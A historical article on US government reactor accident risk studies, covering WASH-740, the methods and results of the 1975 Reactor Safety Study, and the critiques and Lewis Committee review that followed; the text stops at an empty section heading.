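# US Government Studies of Reactor Accident Risk, from WASH-1400 to SOARCA and After

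## What a reactor risk study calculates, and why the government wanted one

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear power plant is a calculation that lists the accidents that might happen there, estimates how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, and combines the results. The US government has paid for such calculations since 1972, first through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and from 1975 through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work. The best known are the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400; NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of five plants; and the later State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). The newest study covers everything on the site of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the NRC issued a draft of its summary report in May 2026.

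Agency staff, national laboratories and private contractors shared the work, in proportions that varied by study. The AEC did most of its work this way. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, counts about 7,200 AEC employees in 1969 and some 125,000 people working for its contractors. Outside organizations ran even the national laboratories. About ten of the 60 people who produced the 1975 study worked for the AEC, and the rest came from national and private laboratories and from universities.

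### How a core melts and whom it harms

The plants studied are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and keeps the chain reaction going. A large one of the 1970s held about 100 tons of uranium in metal rods half an inch thick and twelve feet long, inside a steel vessel full of water. Heat from the splitting uranium atoms makes steam, which turns a turbine. The split atoms leave radioactive fragments in the fuel, including iodine, cesium and strontium. These fission products can hurt people outside the plant if they escape. They also keep heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor cannot simply be switched off.

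Operators can stop the chain reaction promptly, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat starts at a few percent of full power, or something like 100 megawatts of heat in a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and it falls slowly. If no water carries it away, the fuel heats up until it melts, at about 5,000 °F according to the NRC. This can happen in two broad ways. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or valve breaks, the high-pressure water flashes to steam and escapes, and the emergency core cooling system fails to replace it. In a transient, such as a loss of power from the grid, the piping stays intact and the reactor shuts down, but the systems that should remove the decay heat fail and the water boils away. A transient can also melt the core if the shutdown system fails.

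The containment is a nearly leaktight building around the reactor, with sprays, pools or filters that remove radioactive material from the air inside. WASH-1400, the 1975 study, predicted that the containment would eventually fail after any core melt. In the milder case, the molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor, and the soil below would trap most of the radioactive material that escaped. Steam pressure or flying debris could also break the building open above ground, which the study judged less likely but much worse. Even a containment that eventually fails can greatly reduce the release if it holds for some hours, because much of the airborne material settles on surfaces inside during that time. Analysts use "source term" to mean the amount, chemical form and timing of the release.

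An early fatality is a death from acute radiation injury within weeks or months. It takes a high dose, so most of the people at risk are near the plant, and timely evacuation can save them. A latent cancer fatality occurs years or decades after exposure. As the NRC explained in its treatment of late effects, doctors cannot tell a radiation-induced cancer from a spontaneous one. Analysts therefore add up the dose across the whole exposed population and multiply the total by a number of cancers per unit of dose. A tiny dose to each of millions of people can thus produce more calculated deaths than a large dose to each of a few hundred, though experts still dispute whether cancers remain proportional to dose at the lowest doses.

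### Design-basis accidents and the three questions

Before PRA, regulators judged a plant by its design-basis accidents, a list of faults that the design had to withstand. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history booklet, gives examples such as a major rupture in the cooling system or the ejection of a control rod. These were originally called "maximum credible accidents". Regulators relied on engineering judgment to decide which accidents were credible, and they included loss of outside power but not a meteor strike.

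For each accident on the list, designers assumed that the most important single piece of safety equipment also failed, and showed with deliberately pessimistic calculations that the core would still not melt. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* criticizes this method for treating frequent faults and rare catastrophes alike and for giving no figure for the risk. The method also considers only one extra failure, although a core melt usually takes several.

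Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) addresses three questions that John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan set out in a 1981 article: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? For reactors, analysts divide the work into levels. A Level 1 study covers accidents up to core damage. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Level 2 follows each accident through the containment to estimate the source term, the radioactive material released to the environment. Level 3 accounts for weather, population and evacuation to estimate doses, deaths and costs.

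Level 1 relies mainly on two kinds of diagram. One is the event tree, which starts with an initiating fault and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2017) gives a simple example in which a cooling pipe breaks. The tree branches on whether the reactor shuts down, then on whether each of two emergency pumps delivers water, and then on whether the plant can keep removing heat. To get the frequency of one path, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating fault by the probability of every branch along the path. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage.

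The branch probabilities come from fault trees. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system, say a pump that delivers no water, and works backwards to causes such as a bad switch, a loss of electricity, a stuck valve or a maintenance error. If any one cause is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is approximately right if they are small. If several independent failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies them. Fault trees are useful because whole emergency systems have rarely been seen to fail, while switches and valves fail often enough to count.

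### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A plant loses power from the grid 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. It has two backup diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling systems, and each fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, the plant is in station blackout, without any alternating current. Assume that a blackout always damages the core. (In a real plant batteries would buy some time, and the grid might come back.)

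If the generators fail independently, the core damage frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per reactor-year, or once in 100,000 reactor-years.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each generator's failures are common-cause failures, which disable both generators at once. Contaminated fuel could do this, as could a mechanic making the same mistake on both. Each generator still fails 1 time in 100, but 0.001 of that is shared and only 0.009 is its own. The chance that both fail is 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009), or about 0.00108, and the core damage frequency rises to 0.000108, once in about 9,250 reactor-years. That is about eleven times the earlier figure, even though each generator is as reliable as before. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared failures, and the 10 percent estimate is the number an analyst is least likely to have good data for. A third generator hardly helps if the shared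 cause disables it too. The frequency falls only to once in about 10,000 reactor-years, whereas simple multiplication would give once in ten million.

For Level 2, suppose the containment fails early in one out of ten core-damage accidents. For Level 3, suppose that in one out of ten of these releases the wind blows towards a town and the radiation kills 50 people within weeks, and that the average release causes 1,000 cancer deaths over the following decades.

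| Invented example | Independent failures | 10 percent common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both generators fail when needed | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Core damage frequency, per reactor-year | 0.00001 | 0.000108 |
| Large releases, per reactor-year | 0.000001 | 0.0000108 |
| Average early deaths, per reactor-year | 0.000005 | 0.000054 |
| Average latent cancer deaths, per reactor-year | 0.001 | 0.0108 |

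The last figure in the right-hand column is an average of about one death a century. In the model, nearly every century has no deaths, and a very rare one has about a thousand. A report can give either the harm per year or the conditional risk, which is the harm if the accident happens. In this example, the conditional risk is more than 90,000 times the harm per year.

Estimates in real disputes over common causes have differed by more than these columns do. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an argument that began in 1969 over the scram system, which shuts a reactor down in an emergency. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisory committee, estimated that scrams failed about once in a thousand demands, allowing for common causes such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect. A defect of that kind had already disabled the scram relays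 at a West German reactor. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of the resulting accident below one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense". The company presumably reached it by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures as if they were independent.

### Hanford and the first attempts

The effort to estimate the probability of a reactor accident began with the Hanford reactors in Washington state, which General Electric ran for the AEC to make plutonium for weapons. A committee of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller considered them the AEC's least safe reactors. The committee wanted an empty zone around each reactor. Its formula set the zone's radius in miles at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, which gives five miles for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts. The zones for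 Hanford's reactors extended beyond the site, even though it was enormous. The committee then asked for "foolproof" safety devices, but General Electric never found any. Closing the reactors was hardly an option, since the country wanted the plutonium.

A numerical estimate of risk might have broken the deadlock. In 1950 the committee indicated that it would stop worrying if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. Three years later, General Electric's director of statistics at Hanford proposed a way to do this in a memorandum, "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". The memorandum treated a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so analysts could study each link separately and combine the results. PRA would take the same basic approach twenty years later. The Hanford effort lasted eight months. According to Bartel, the staff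 could not imagine all the paths to failure, their failure records did not suit the statistical method, the people who understood statistics knew too little about reactors, and the engineers knew too little about statistics. The company kept collecting data on components, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they still had no working model.

### WASH-740 and the update nobody published

Civilian power raised the same problem in public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Congress's powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw its work. While Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which dealt with indemnity for nuclear accidents, the Joint Committee asked how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the analysis, which the AEC published in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences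 of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

The Brookhaven analysts considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, small by later standards, which they placed 30 miles upwind of a major city (Nuclear Monitor, 2007). In the worst case, the coolant escaped and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. They estimated that this would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the same figures.

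The AEC could estimate the likelihood of such an accident only by polling experts, some of whom refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that such a number existed. The AEC settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year and conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". People remembered the report's specific death toll rather than this uncertain probability. Dixy Lee Ray, a later AEC chairman, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

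In 1964 the Joint Committee wanted a new edition. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that applying the same methods to bigger reactors might well produce estimates of bigger disasters. A committee member expected the containment buildings and safety systems on new plants to lower the figures. The update's estimates were higher, as Pittman had warned, reaching 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. Larger reactors hold more fission products, and a worst-case calculation gives little credit for equipment that mainly makes the worst case less likely.

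The AEC then tried to soften the result with probabilities. It hired Planning Research Corporation, a Los Angeles firm, which produced *Probabilistic methodology for safety analysis of nuclear power reactors* (Mulvihill, 1966). From the little operating experience available, the firm concluded that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in every 500 years of operation. Such a short record could support only an upper limit, and this one was not reassuring, because it allowed two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, gave a probability between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup> per year.

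Wellock does not name the source of the second estimate, while Bartel credits it to the same firm but garbles the name as "Research Planning". Bartel's booklet also misprints the most optimistic figure as 10<sup>-6</sup>. It says a reactor would then run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident, which fits only 10<sup>-16</sup>, since 10<sup>16</sup> years is about 700,000 times 14 billion.

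The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless. According to Bartel, the agency understood that the enormous error arose because nobody knew how to estimate common-cause failures. The agency told the Joint Committee that the consequences grew with plant size, and it did not publish the update.

### Why the question came back

The AEC did not need to estimate the probability of a severe accident as long as it could claim that containment would hold whatever happened to the core. It could no longer claim this after 1966, when experts reviewing two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core might melt through its vessel and breach the containment building. Reactor safety then "became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic,'" in the words of Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He saw that the AEC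 now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to matter.

By then the methods had improved. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US missile program, and Douglas United Nuclear, the later operator of Hanford, adapted them to the reactors there. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit curve for reactor siting and design. The permitted probability of an accident fell as its release of radioactive iodine grew, and fell especially steeply for the largest releases. Two years later Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles, argued that the public would accept nuclear power once experts compared its risks and benefits with those of other technologies.

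Hanauer doubted that analysts could list every way a plant might fail, or that they had the failure rates they needed. AEC staff had meanwhile adopted an informal goal of a one-in-a-million chance of a major accident and a one-in-ten-million chance of any single type. If the second figure is taken per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met it would average one such accident every 100,000 years, so no operating record could confirm that the goal had been met.

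Politics forced the decision. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, already a critic of the AEC's weapons tests in that state, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised an entirely new study, this time with probabilities. It then assigned the job to a few staff members with a budget of about $200,000, and they made no progress.

Environmental law added to the pressure. The AEC had been leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be 10<sup>-8</sup>, too low to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for that figure beyond the AEC's judgment, and in 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards. Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the Joint Committee, persuaded the committee to ask for the study. In March 1972 the AEC approached Norman Rasmussen,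 a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead what became WASH-1400. The old update came out in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for it. R. E. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, expected Rasmussen's study to "bury" WASH-740.

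## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

Hanauer, also at the AEC, did not share Hollingsworth's confidence. After meeting Rasmussen to plan the work, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision, and Hanauer conceded that the team might have to learn by trying. According to Wellock, some of the planned tasks were familiar from WASH-740, such as estimating how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm. The hard part was building fault trees for a whole plant and estimating the probabilities of accidents.

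Rasmussen worked part-time, so Levine ran the project from day to day as staff director. Levine had such a temper that some staff members stood in his office so they could dodge anything he threw. He wanted regulators to use risk assessment in their work, while the commissioners mostly hoped to reassure the public. One commissioner, James Ramey, remembered the failed update of WASH-740 and did not want any consequences calculated until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said in January 1973.

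Ramey gave in that May, when Rasmussen offered a rough forecast. He estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million, and of the worst case, with 1,400 early deaths, at one in ten billion years. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, so he based the forecast mostly on judgment.

According to the NRC, the study took 70 person-years and about $4 million. It began in the summer of 1972, produced a draft in August 1974 and ended with the final report in October 1975. Most of the team worked at AEC headquarters. Boeing supplied fault-tree analysts, Sandia Laboratories worked on failure data and consequences, and Battelle's laboratories studied how radioactive material escapes from a damaged plant.

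The team modeled two plants, the largest of each main type that were about to start operating. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia (788 megawatts) is a pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to prevent boiling and makes steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania (1,065 megawatts) is a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself. The team extrapolated from these two plants to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It argued that this would overstate the risk, because most of the others were newer and had to meet stricter rules, but it left to later research the question of how well two plants could represent the rest.

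### From a fault to a melted core

The analysts first identified where a plant held enough radioactive material to matter. The core holds more than twenty times as much as the spent fuel pool does on average, and only melting could release a large part of it, so they looked for faults that could lead to melting. They estimated the frequency of a pipe break more than six inches across at 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year, and that of a break between half an inch and two inches at 10<sup>-3</sup>. Transients that required a shutdown occurred about ten times a year at every plant and were nearly always harmless.

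The team had planned to use only fault trees. These worked well for single systems but poorly for the way systems affect one another, so the team adapted the decision trees used in business and called them event trees. An event tree lets the analyst remove impossible paths. In the study's simplified example, a pipe breaks, and then electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactive material from the air, and the containment can each work or fail, which gives 16 paths. But the other systems all need electricity, so they fail if the power does, and only nine paths remain. The real trees produced about 1,000 sequences that ended in a melted core. The study usually counted a partly working system as failed, and it counted a partly melted core as fully melted.

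Failure rates were harder to get because US commercial plants of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, too few to show how often most components fail. The team borrowed rates from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants, and raised them for parts that would have to work in hot steam or intense radiation.

The Reactor Safety Study gave each failure rate a lognormal distribution, with a range that extended by the same factor above and below the median. The factor was usually 3 or 10 and occasionally 30. A computer then picked a random value from every range, calculated the chance that the whole system would fail, and repeated this many times to get a range for that chance. The study mostly reports medians, which are lower than the averages because a few very high values pull up the average of a lognormal distribution but not its median. If 90 percent of the values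 lie within a factor of 10 of the median, the average is about 2.7 times the median.

The fault trees also needed rates for human error. If a large pipe broke at Surry, for example, operators would have to realign the emergency cooling system after it finished injecting fresh water, so it could recirculate water from the bottom of the containment. The team's figures imply that this step would fail roughly once in a hundred such accidents, largely because of operator error. In many systems, mistakes by operators, testers and maintenance crews contributed more to the chance of failure than hardware faults did.

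### Failures with a shared cause

The team called common-cause failures "common mode failures" and considered them the most uncertain part of the work. When it could identify a link between two failures, it modeled that link directly. At Surry, two check valves in series separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency piping built for only 600. The plant had no way to detect that one valve had stuck open, so a single further failure could burst the piping outside the containment and disable part of the emergency cooling. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year and calculated that testing each valve monthly would reduce that frequency by a factor of about 20.

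The analysts often suspected that two failures were linked but could not specify how. In those cases, they set limits on the probability that both would occur. The lower limit treated the failures as independent and multiplied their probabilities. The upper limit assumed that whatever caused one failure always caused the other, so it equaled the probability of a single failure. They then took the geometric mean of the two limits, the square root of their product.

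WASH-1400 used this method for earthquakes. In a moderately strong earthquake, each safety system had a 0.001 chance of failing. The chance that two would fail therefore lay between 0.000001 and 0.001. The team called the geometric mean, about 0.00003, a reasonable value "in the absence of more precise information". It was a factor of 30 from either limit. The team concluded that earthquakes caused core melts about once in ten million reactor-years, too rarely to affect the total.

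In the invented example above, each of the two diesel generators fails 1 time in 100, so the limits are 0.0001 and 0.01 and their geometric mean is 0.001. This is nearly the same as the 0.00108 that came from supposing that a tenth of the failures were shared. But the share implied by the rule is always the square root of the failure probability, so it falls to about 3 percent for systems that fail 1 time in 1,000 and to 1 percent for those that fail 1 time in 10,000. The rule therefore implies a smaller share of common failures for systems that appear more reliable on their own, and there is no engineering reason why that should be so. If the true probability of both systems failing were near the upper limit, it would be many times higher than the geometric mean.

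### A station blackout at Surry

The team grouped the 1,000 sequences into release categories rather than calculating a separate release for each. For Surry, it ran 38 representative cases through a computer program and sorted the results into nine categories, seven of them for melted cores. Peach Bottom had five categories, four with melting. According to the NRC's *Releases from Containment*, the consequence model took as input each category's frequency and the fractions of the core's iodine, cesium and other elements that would escape.

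One of the most important accident sequences at Surry was a station blackout, which WASH-1400 labeled TMLB′. The plant loses grid power, and with it the equipment that normally removes heat. The auxiliary feedwater system, which should take over, also fails. If grid power does not return within about an hour, the core will melt. If power is still out after about three hours, the sprays and coolers cannot run in time to protect the containment building, and pressure will probably burst it.

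| Step in the blackout sequence | Frequency or chance | Running total, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | 0.2 per year | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails | 0.00015 | 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Grid power is not back within about an hour | 0.2 | 6 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Power returns too late for the containment systems | 0.5 | 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Pressure bursts the containment | 0.6 | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |

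The figure for auxiliary feedwater already includes a dependency. With grid power available, the system would fail only about 4 times in 100,000. Without grid power, its electric pumps needed the emergency diesel generators. Surry's two reactors shared one generator, which could serve only one reactor if both lost the grid together.

The Reactor Safety Study assigned this sequence to release category 2, in which about 70 percent of the core's iodine and half its cesium escape, with an hour's warning for evacuation. The category's total frequency was 8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year. The blackout accounted for about a quarter of that and the check valves for about half.

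Because some sequences might belong in a neighboring category, the team also added a tenth of each category's probability to the categories on either side. The sequences assigned to category 6 had a combined probability of less than 10<sup>-6</sup>, but the final figure was 6 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, most of which came from the much more frequent category 7.

### From the release to the death toll

The consequence model, the basis for the later CRAC computer code, followed each release downwind as a plume that spread, rose if it was hot, and lost material to the ground and to rain. The weather data were hourly records for a year at six sites typical of US reactor locations. The model drew 90 starting times from these records and gave each an equal probability. For population, the team used census data for 16 wedge-shaped sectors around each of 68 reactor sites. The team multiplied the probabilities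 of the release, the weather and the exposed population as if they were independent, for 140,000 combinations in all.

The model assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, at speeds based on past American evacuations in other kinds of emergency. For those who did not get away in time, it converted dose into a chance of early death, defined as death within a year. The chance was 1 in 10,000 at a whole-body dose of 320 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation). It rose to one half at 510 rads and near certainty at 750.

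For later cancers, the team's health advisers treated a risk proportional to dose as an upper bound. They recommended a lower estimate for small doses received slowly, which roughly halved the number of cancers. Counting cancers organ by organ then roughly doubled the number. The final model estimated about 100 cancer deaths per million person-rem, a unit for the combined dose of everyone exposed.

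### The results

The final report puts the chance of a core melt at 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year, or one in 20,000. The release categories with melting add up to about 6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> at Surry, a pressurized-water reactor, and 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> at Peach Bottom, a boiling-water reactor. The combined figure fits an average weighted by the number of reactors of each type, since pressurized-water reactors were about twice as common. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors running could expect an average of one core melt every 200 years.

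The main report attaches an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction to the probabilities on its consequence curves. If the same factor applied to core melt, the range would be one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. Operating experience could not narrow that range much. Commercial and military reactors together had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. From this the team inferred a rate below 10<sup>-3</sup>, which is compatible with the estimate but also with a rate ten times higher.

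The curves give the chance of an accident at least as bad as a given size. In this table each column comes from its own curve:

| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Cancer deaths per year, for about 30 years | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (any core melt) | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | under $0.1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | fewer than 1 | 170 | $0.9 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | $3 billion |
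| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

The largest accident calculated, with 3,300 early deaths, required one of the biggest releases to coincide with the worst weather and a densely populated sector. Fewer than one core melt in ten led to such a release, the worst weather occurred less than a tenth of the time, and fewer than one sector in a hundred was densely populated. Even so, the study found that an accident on the scale of the worst case Rasmussen had used to win over Ramey was more than ten times as likely as he had told Ramey.

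The cancer column is easy to misread because it gives deaths per year. For the largest accident, 1,500 deaths a year for 30 years comes to 45,000, the same as the death toll in the AEC's unpublished update of WASH-740, though spread over decades instead of occurring at once. The team expected these deaths to occur among about 10 million people who already had 17,000 fatal cancers a year. It thought the 9 percent increase would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation.

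These estimates differ from those in the draft, which drew some 1,800 pages of comments from about 90 organizations and individuals, according to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The estimated frequency of core melt fell slightly, from 6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year, but the average number of latent cancers rose about sevenfold, well outside the draft's error band of a factor of 3. It rose mainly because the draft had used the wrong rate for the weathering of cesium from the ground. The team also added electrical fires after one damaged cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. It estimated that such fires would cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth as often as all other causes combined, and considered this within the study's existing uncertainty.

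### What the team had not expected

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study estimated that such ruptures would cause only about a twentieth of core melts at Surry. Breaks between half an inch and two inches across would cause about a third, because they were ten times as common and the emergency pumps meant for them were not much more reliable. At Peach Bottom, nearly all the risk came from transients. In most of the predicted melts there, the reactor shut down but the plant then failed to remove the decay heat. In most of the rest, the reactor failed to shut down promptly, as Epler had feared, though the study considered this far less likely than he did. Even a small leak or a routine shutdown could become dangerous when equipment was out of service or an operator made a mistake.

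The estimated frequency of meltdowns was also a surprise. Engineers had long called a meltdown a one-in-a-million event, but the study put the probability fifty times higher.

This was easier to accept because the study also found that most melts would kill few people or none. The team calculated that one core melt in 170 would cause more than ten early deaths, and one in 500 more than a hundred. The reasons for these low numbers differed between the two plants. In about two-thirds of the melts at Surry, the fuel would sink through the containment floor and only about 2 parts in 100,000 of the iodine would reach the air. Peach Bottom's containment was much smaller, and gases from the melting core would burst it. Roughly nine in ten of its melts would release a tenth or more of the iodine, so the low death toll there depended on the wind, the sparse population and the evacuation.

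### Meteorites, air crashes and poker hands

Few people would read the technical volumes, so the NRC's 12-page executive summary was the main way to convey the findings. It compared nuclear with other risks, a comparison Ramey had added to the plan. The summary estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many Americans. An air crash would kill that many once in 2,000 years, and a fire once in 200. For an individual living near a plant, the yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident was one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in 2 million for lightning.

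All the reactor figures in these comparisons count early deaths only because, according to a footnote, no data on long-term effects existed for the other hazards. The averages in the main report come to 0.003 early deaths a year from 100 reactors, but about two cancer deaths a year when the cancers in the 30 years after each accident are added up. That is some 700 times the number of early deaths used in the comparisons, though still far below the more than 50,000 deaths a year that cars caused.

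The summary also compared recorded deaths from cars and lightning with reactor deaths estimated by a model that no accident had yet tested. It printed error factors under its graphs but gave none for the one-in-5-billion figure. It left out sabotage because the team had found no way to estimate its probability. The summary did say that the team had not judged whether the risks were acceptable, and that a broader part of society should decide.

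AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray had already taken the comparisons further when she presented the first estimates to Congress in 1974. According to Bartel, she likened the chance of a major accident to drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The odds of being dealt four of a kind in five cards are 1 in 4,165, so the odds of two such hands in a row are about 1 in 17 million, or somewhat better if the player may exchange cards. That is near the study's estimate for an accident with 100 early deaths at a given reactor, and about a thousand times rarer than the core melt in its draft. Unlike poker odds, which can be calculated exactly, the study's estimates were uncertain, and reviewers later faulted the study for understating that uncertainty.

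## The critics, the Lewis Committee and the withdrawn summary

Reviewers argued over the Reactor Safety Study from the release of its draft in August 1974 until January 1979, when the NRC withdrew its endorsement of part of it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged most of the technical disputes. These seven experts, usually called the Lewis Committee, thought the method was sound but many of the calculations were poor.

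The first official reviewers were more favorable. In December 1974 the AEC's regulatory staff, who joined the new NRC a month later, called the draft a significant breakthrough. They wanted the team to cover accidents it had left out, but thought the draft's probabilities were generally too high.

The American Physical Society released a study of reactor safety in April 1975. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group that wrote it and presented it in *Nuclear reactor safety* (1975). According to the summary in Physics Today, the group did not review the Reactor Safety Study as such and mainly asked for more safety research. But it recalculated the delayed cancers from a large release and got a much higher total than the Reactor Safety Study's draft had. The study team raised its estimate sevenfold in the final report, which showed that the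 physicists were right that the draft's total was too low.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

Seven months after the draft appeared, an accident tested its completeness. On March 22, 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early. When the other four failed after five and a half hours, the operators could no longer keep the pressure low, and their only remaining source of water was a control rod drive pump too small to supply enough for long. The crew repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

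The Lewis Committee concluded that WASH-1400 had not predicted the Browns Ferry fire, because nobody would learn from reading the study that fires were an important cause of accidents. In response to the fire, the final report had calculated a one in 300 chance that it would have melted the core.

The committee objected to how the team got this figure. One step estimated the chance that the last four valves would fail sooner, while the core was still boiling off water quickly. The team assumed that the valves failed at random, after five and a half hours on average, because that was when they had actually failed. This gives a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure, but the formula gives 63 percent whatever the observed time, so the result contains no information about the valves. All four valves actually ran on compressed air from one tank, which had run out. The committee remarked that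 by the same reasoning a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

The committee therefore declined to say whether Browns Ferry had been a near miss. It was more interested in how people had affected the accident. Human error started the fire and violations of cable-separation rules made it worse, but the operators saved the reactor by improvising. The committee thought the NRC should have used the fire to study these human influences, which were among the hardest to quantify.

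### Criticism of the final report

In June 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency published its 137-page review, EPA (1976). According to the NRC's notes of a meeting with the agency, two large disagreements remained. Their estimates of latent cancers differed by a factor of 4, and the agency wanted to raise the estimated probability of a boiling-water reactor failing to shut down by a factor of ten. The agency also worried that people would misuse the study.

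The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in its 1977 book *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. According to *Cambridge Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (1977), a newspaper report, the group thought there might be a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill nearly 100,000 people, mostly through cancer. The group also pointed out that saboteurs could pick a reactor near a large city and a day when the wind blew towards it, so they would not need the coincidence that made the study's worst accident so improbable. The study had left sabotage out, and the Lewis Committee agreed that nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence.

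The group's most serious charge concerned quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that a plant matches its design. E. Gilbert, a member of the study team, had described two approaches in memos to its leaders. Approach A would look only for evidence that the checks worked, while Approach B would start from the defects that inspectors had found. The published study left out a section on the subject. Daniel Ford, the group's executive director, told the Lewis Committee that this was deliberate dishonesty. The study team said the section was not relevant to its task.

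The committee found the charge "without merit" because Gilbert had recommended Approach B, but it strongly disapproved of the team for considering Approach A at all. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on the committee, dissociated himself from this part of its report. He had some reason to do so, since Gilbert expected even Approach B to support a finding that AEC audits had caught every major defect. Gilbert also told the committee that Rasmussen and Levine were right to omit the section because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts in it, not because it was irrelevant.

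### From a new summary to a technical review

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, held hearings on the study in 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to appoint a group, including critics, to write a new summary because he thought the existing one misled readers about how certain and comprehensive the study was.

Marcus Rowden, the NRC's chairman, declined. He argued that the old summary would remain the study team's view whatever another group wrote, and that the study was only one step in developing a method. Instead, he offered an independent review of the criticisms and the method. Udall accepted this in June, but he insisted that the reviewers say clearly what the study did and did not show about reactor safety.

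Levine, who now directed the NRC's research, recruited Lewis as chairman. The two then redrafted the charter and proposed the members. This was an odd way to start an independent review, but they did not pick only supporters of the study. Besides Lewis and von Hippel, the members were Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory; Herbert Kouts, a former head of reactor safety research at the AEC; Walter Loewenstein of the utilities' research institute; William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency; and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Lewis, Budnitz and von Hippel had all worked on the Physical Society's study. Lewis wrote that the commissioners never tried to influence the result.

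### The control rods and the error bands

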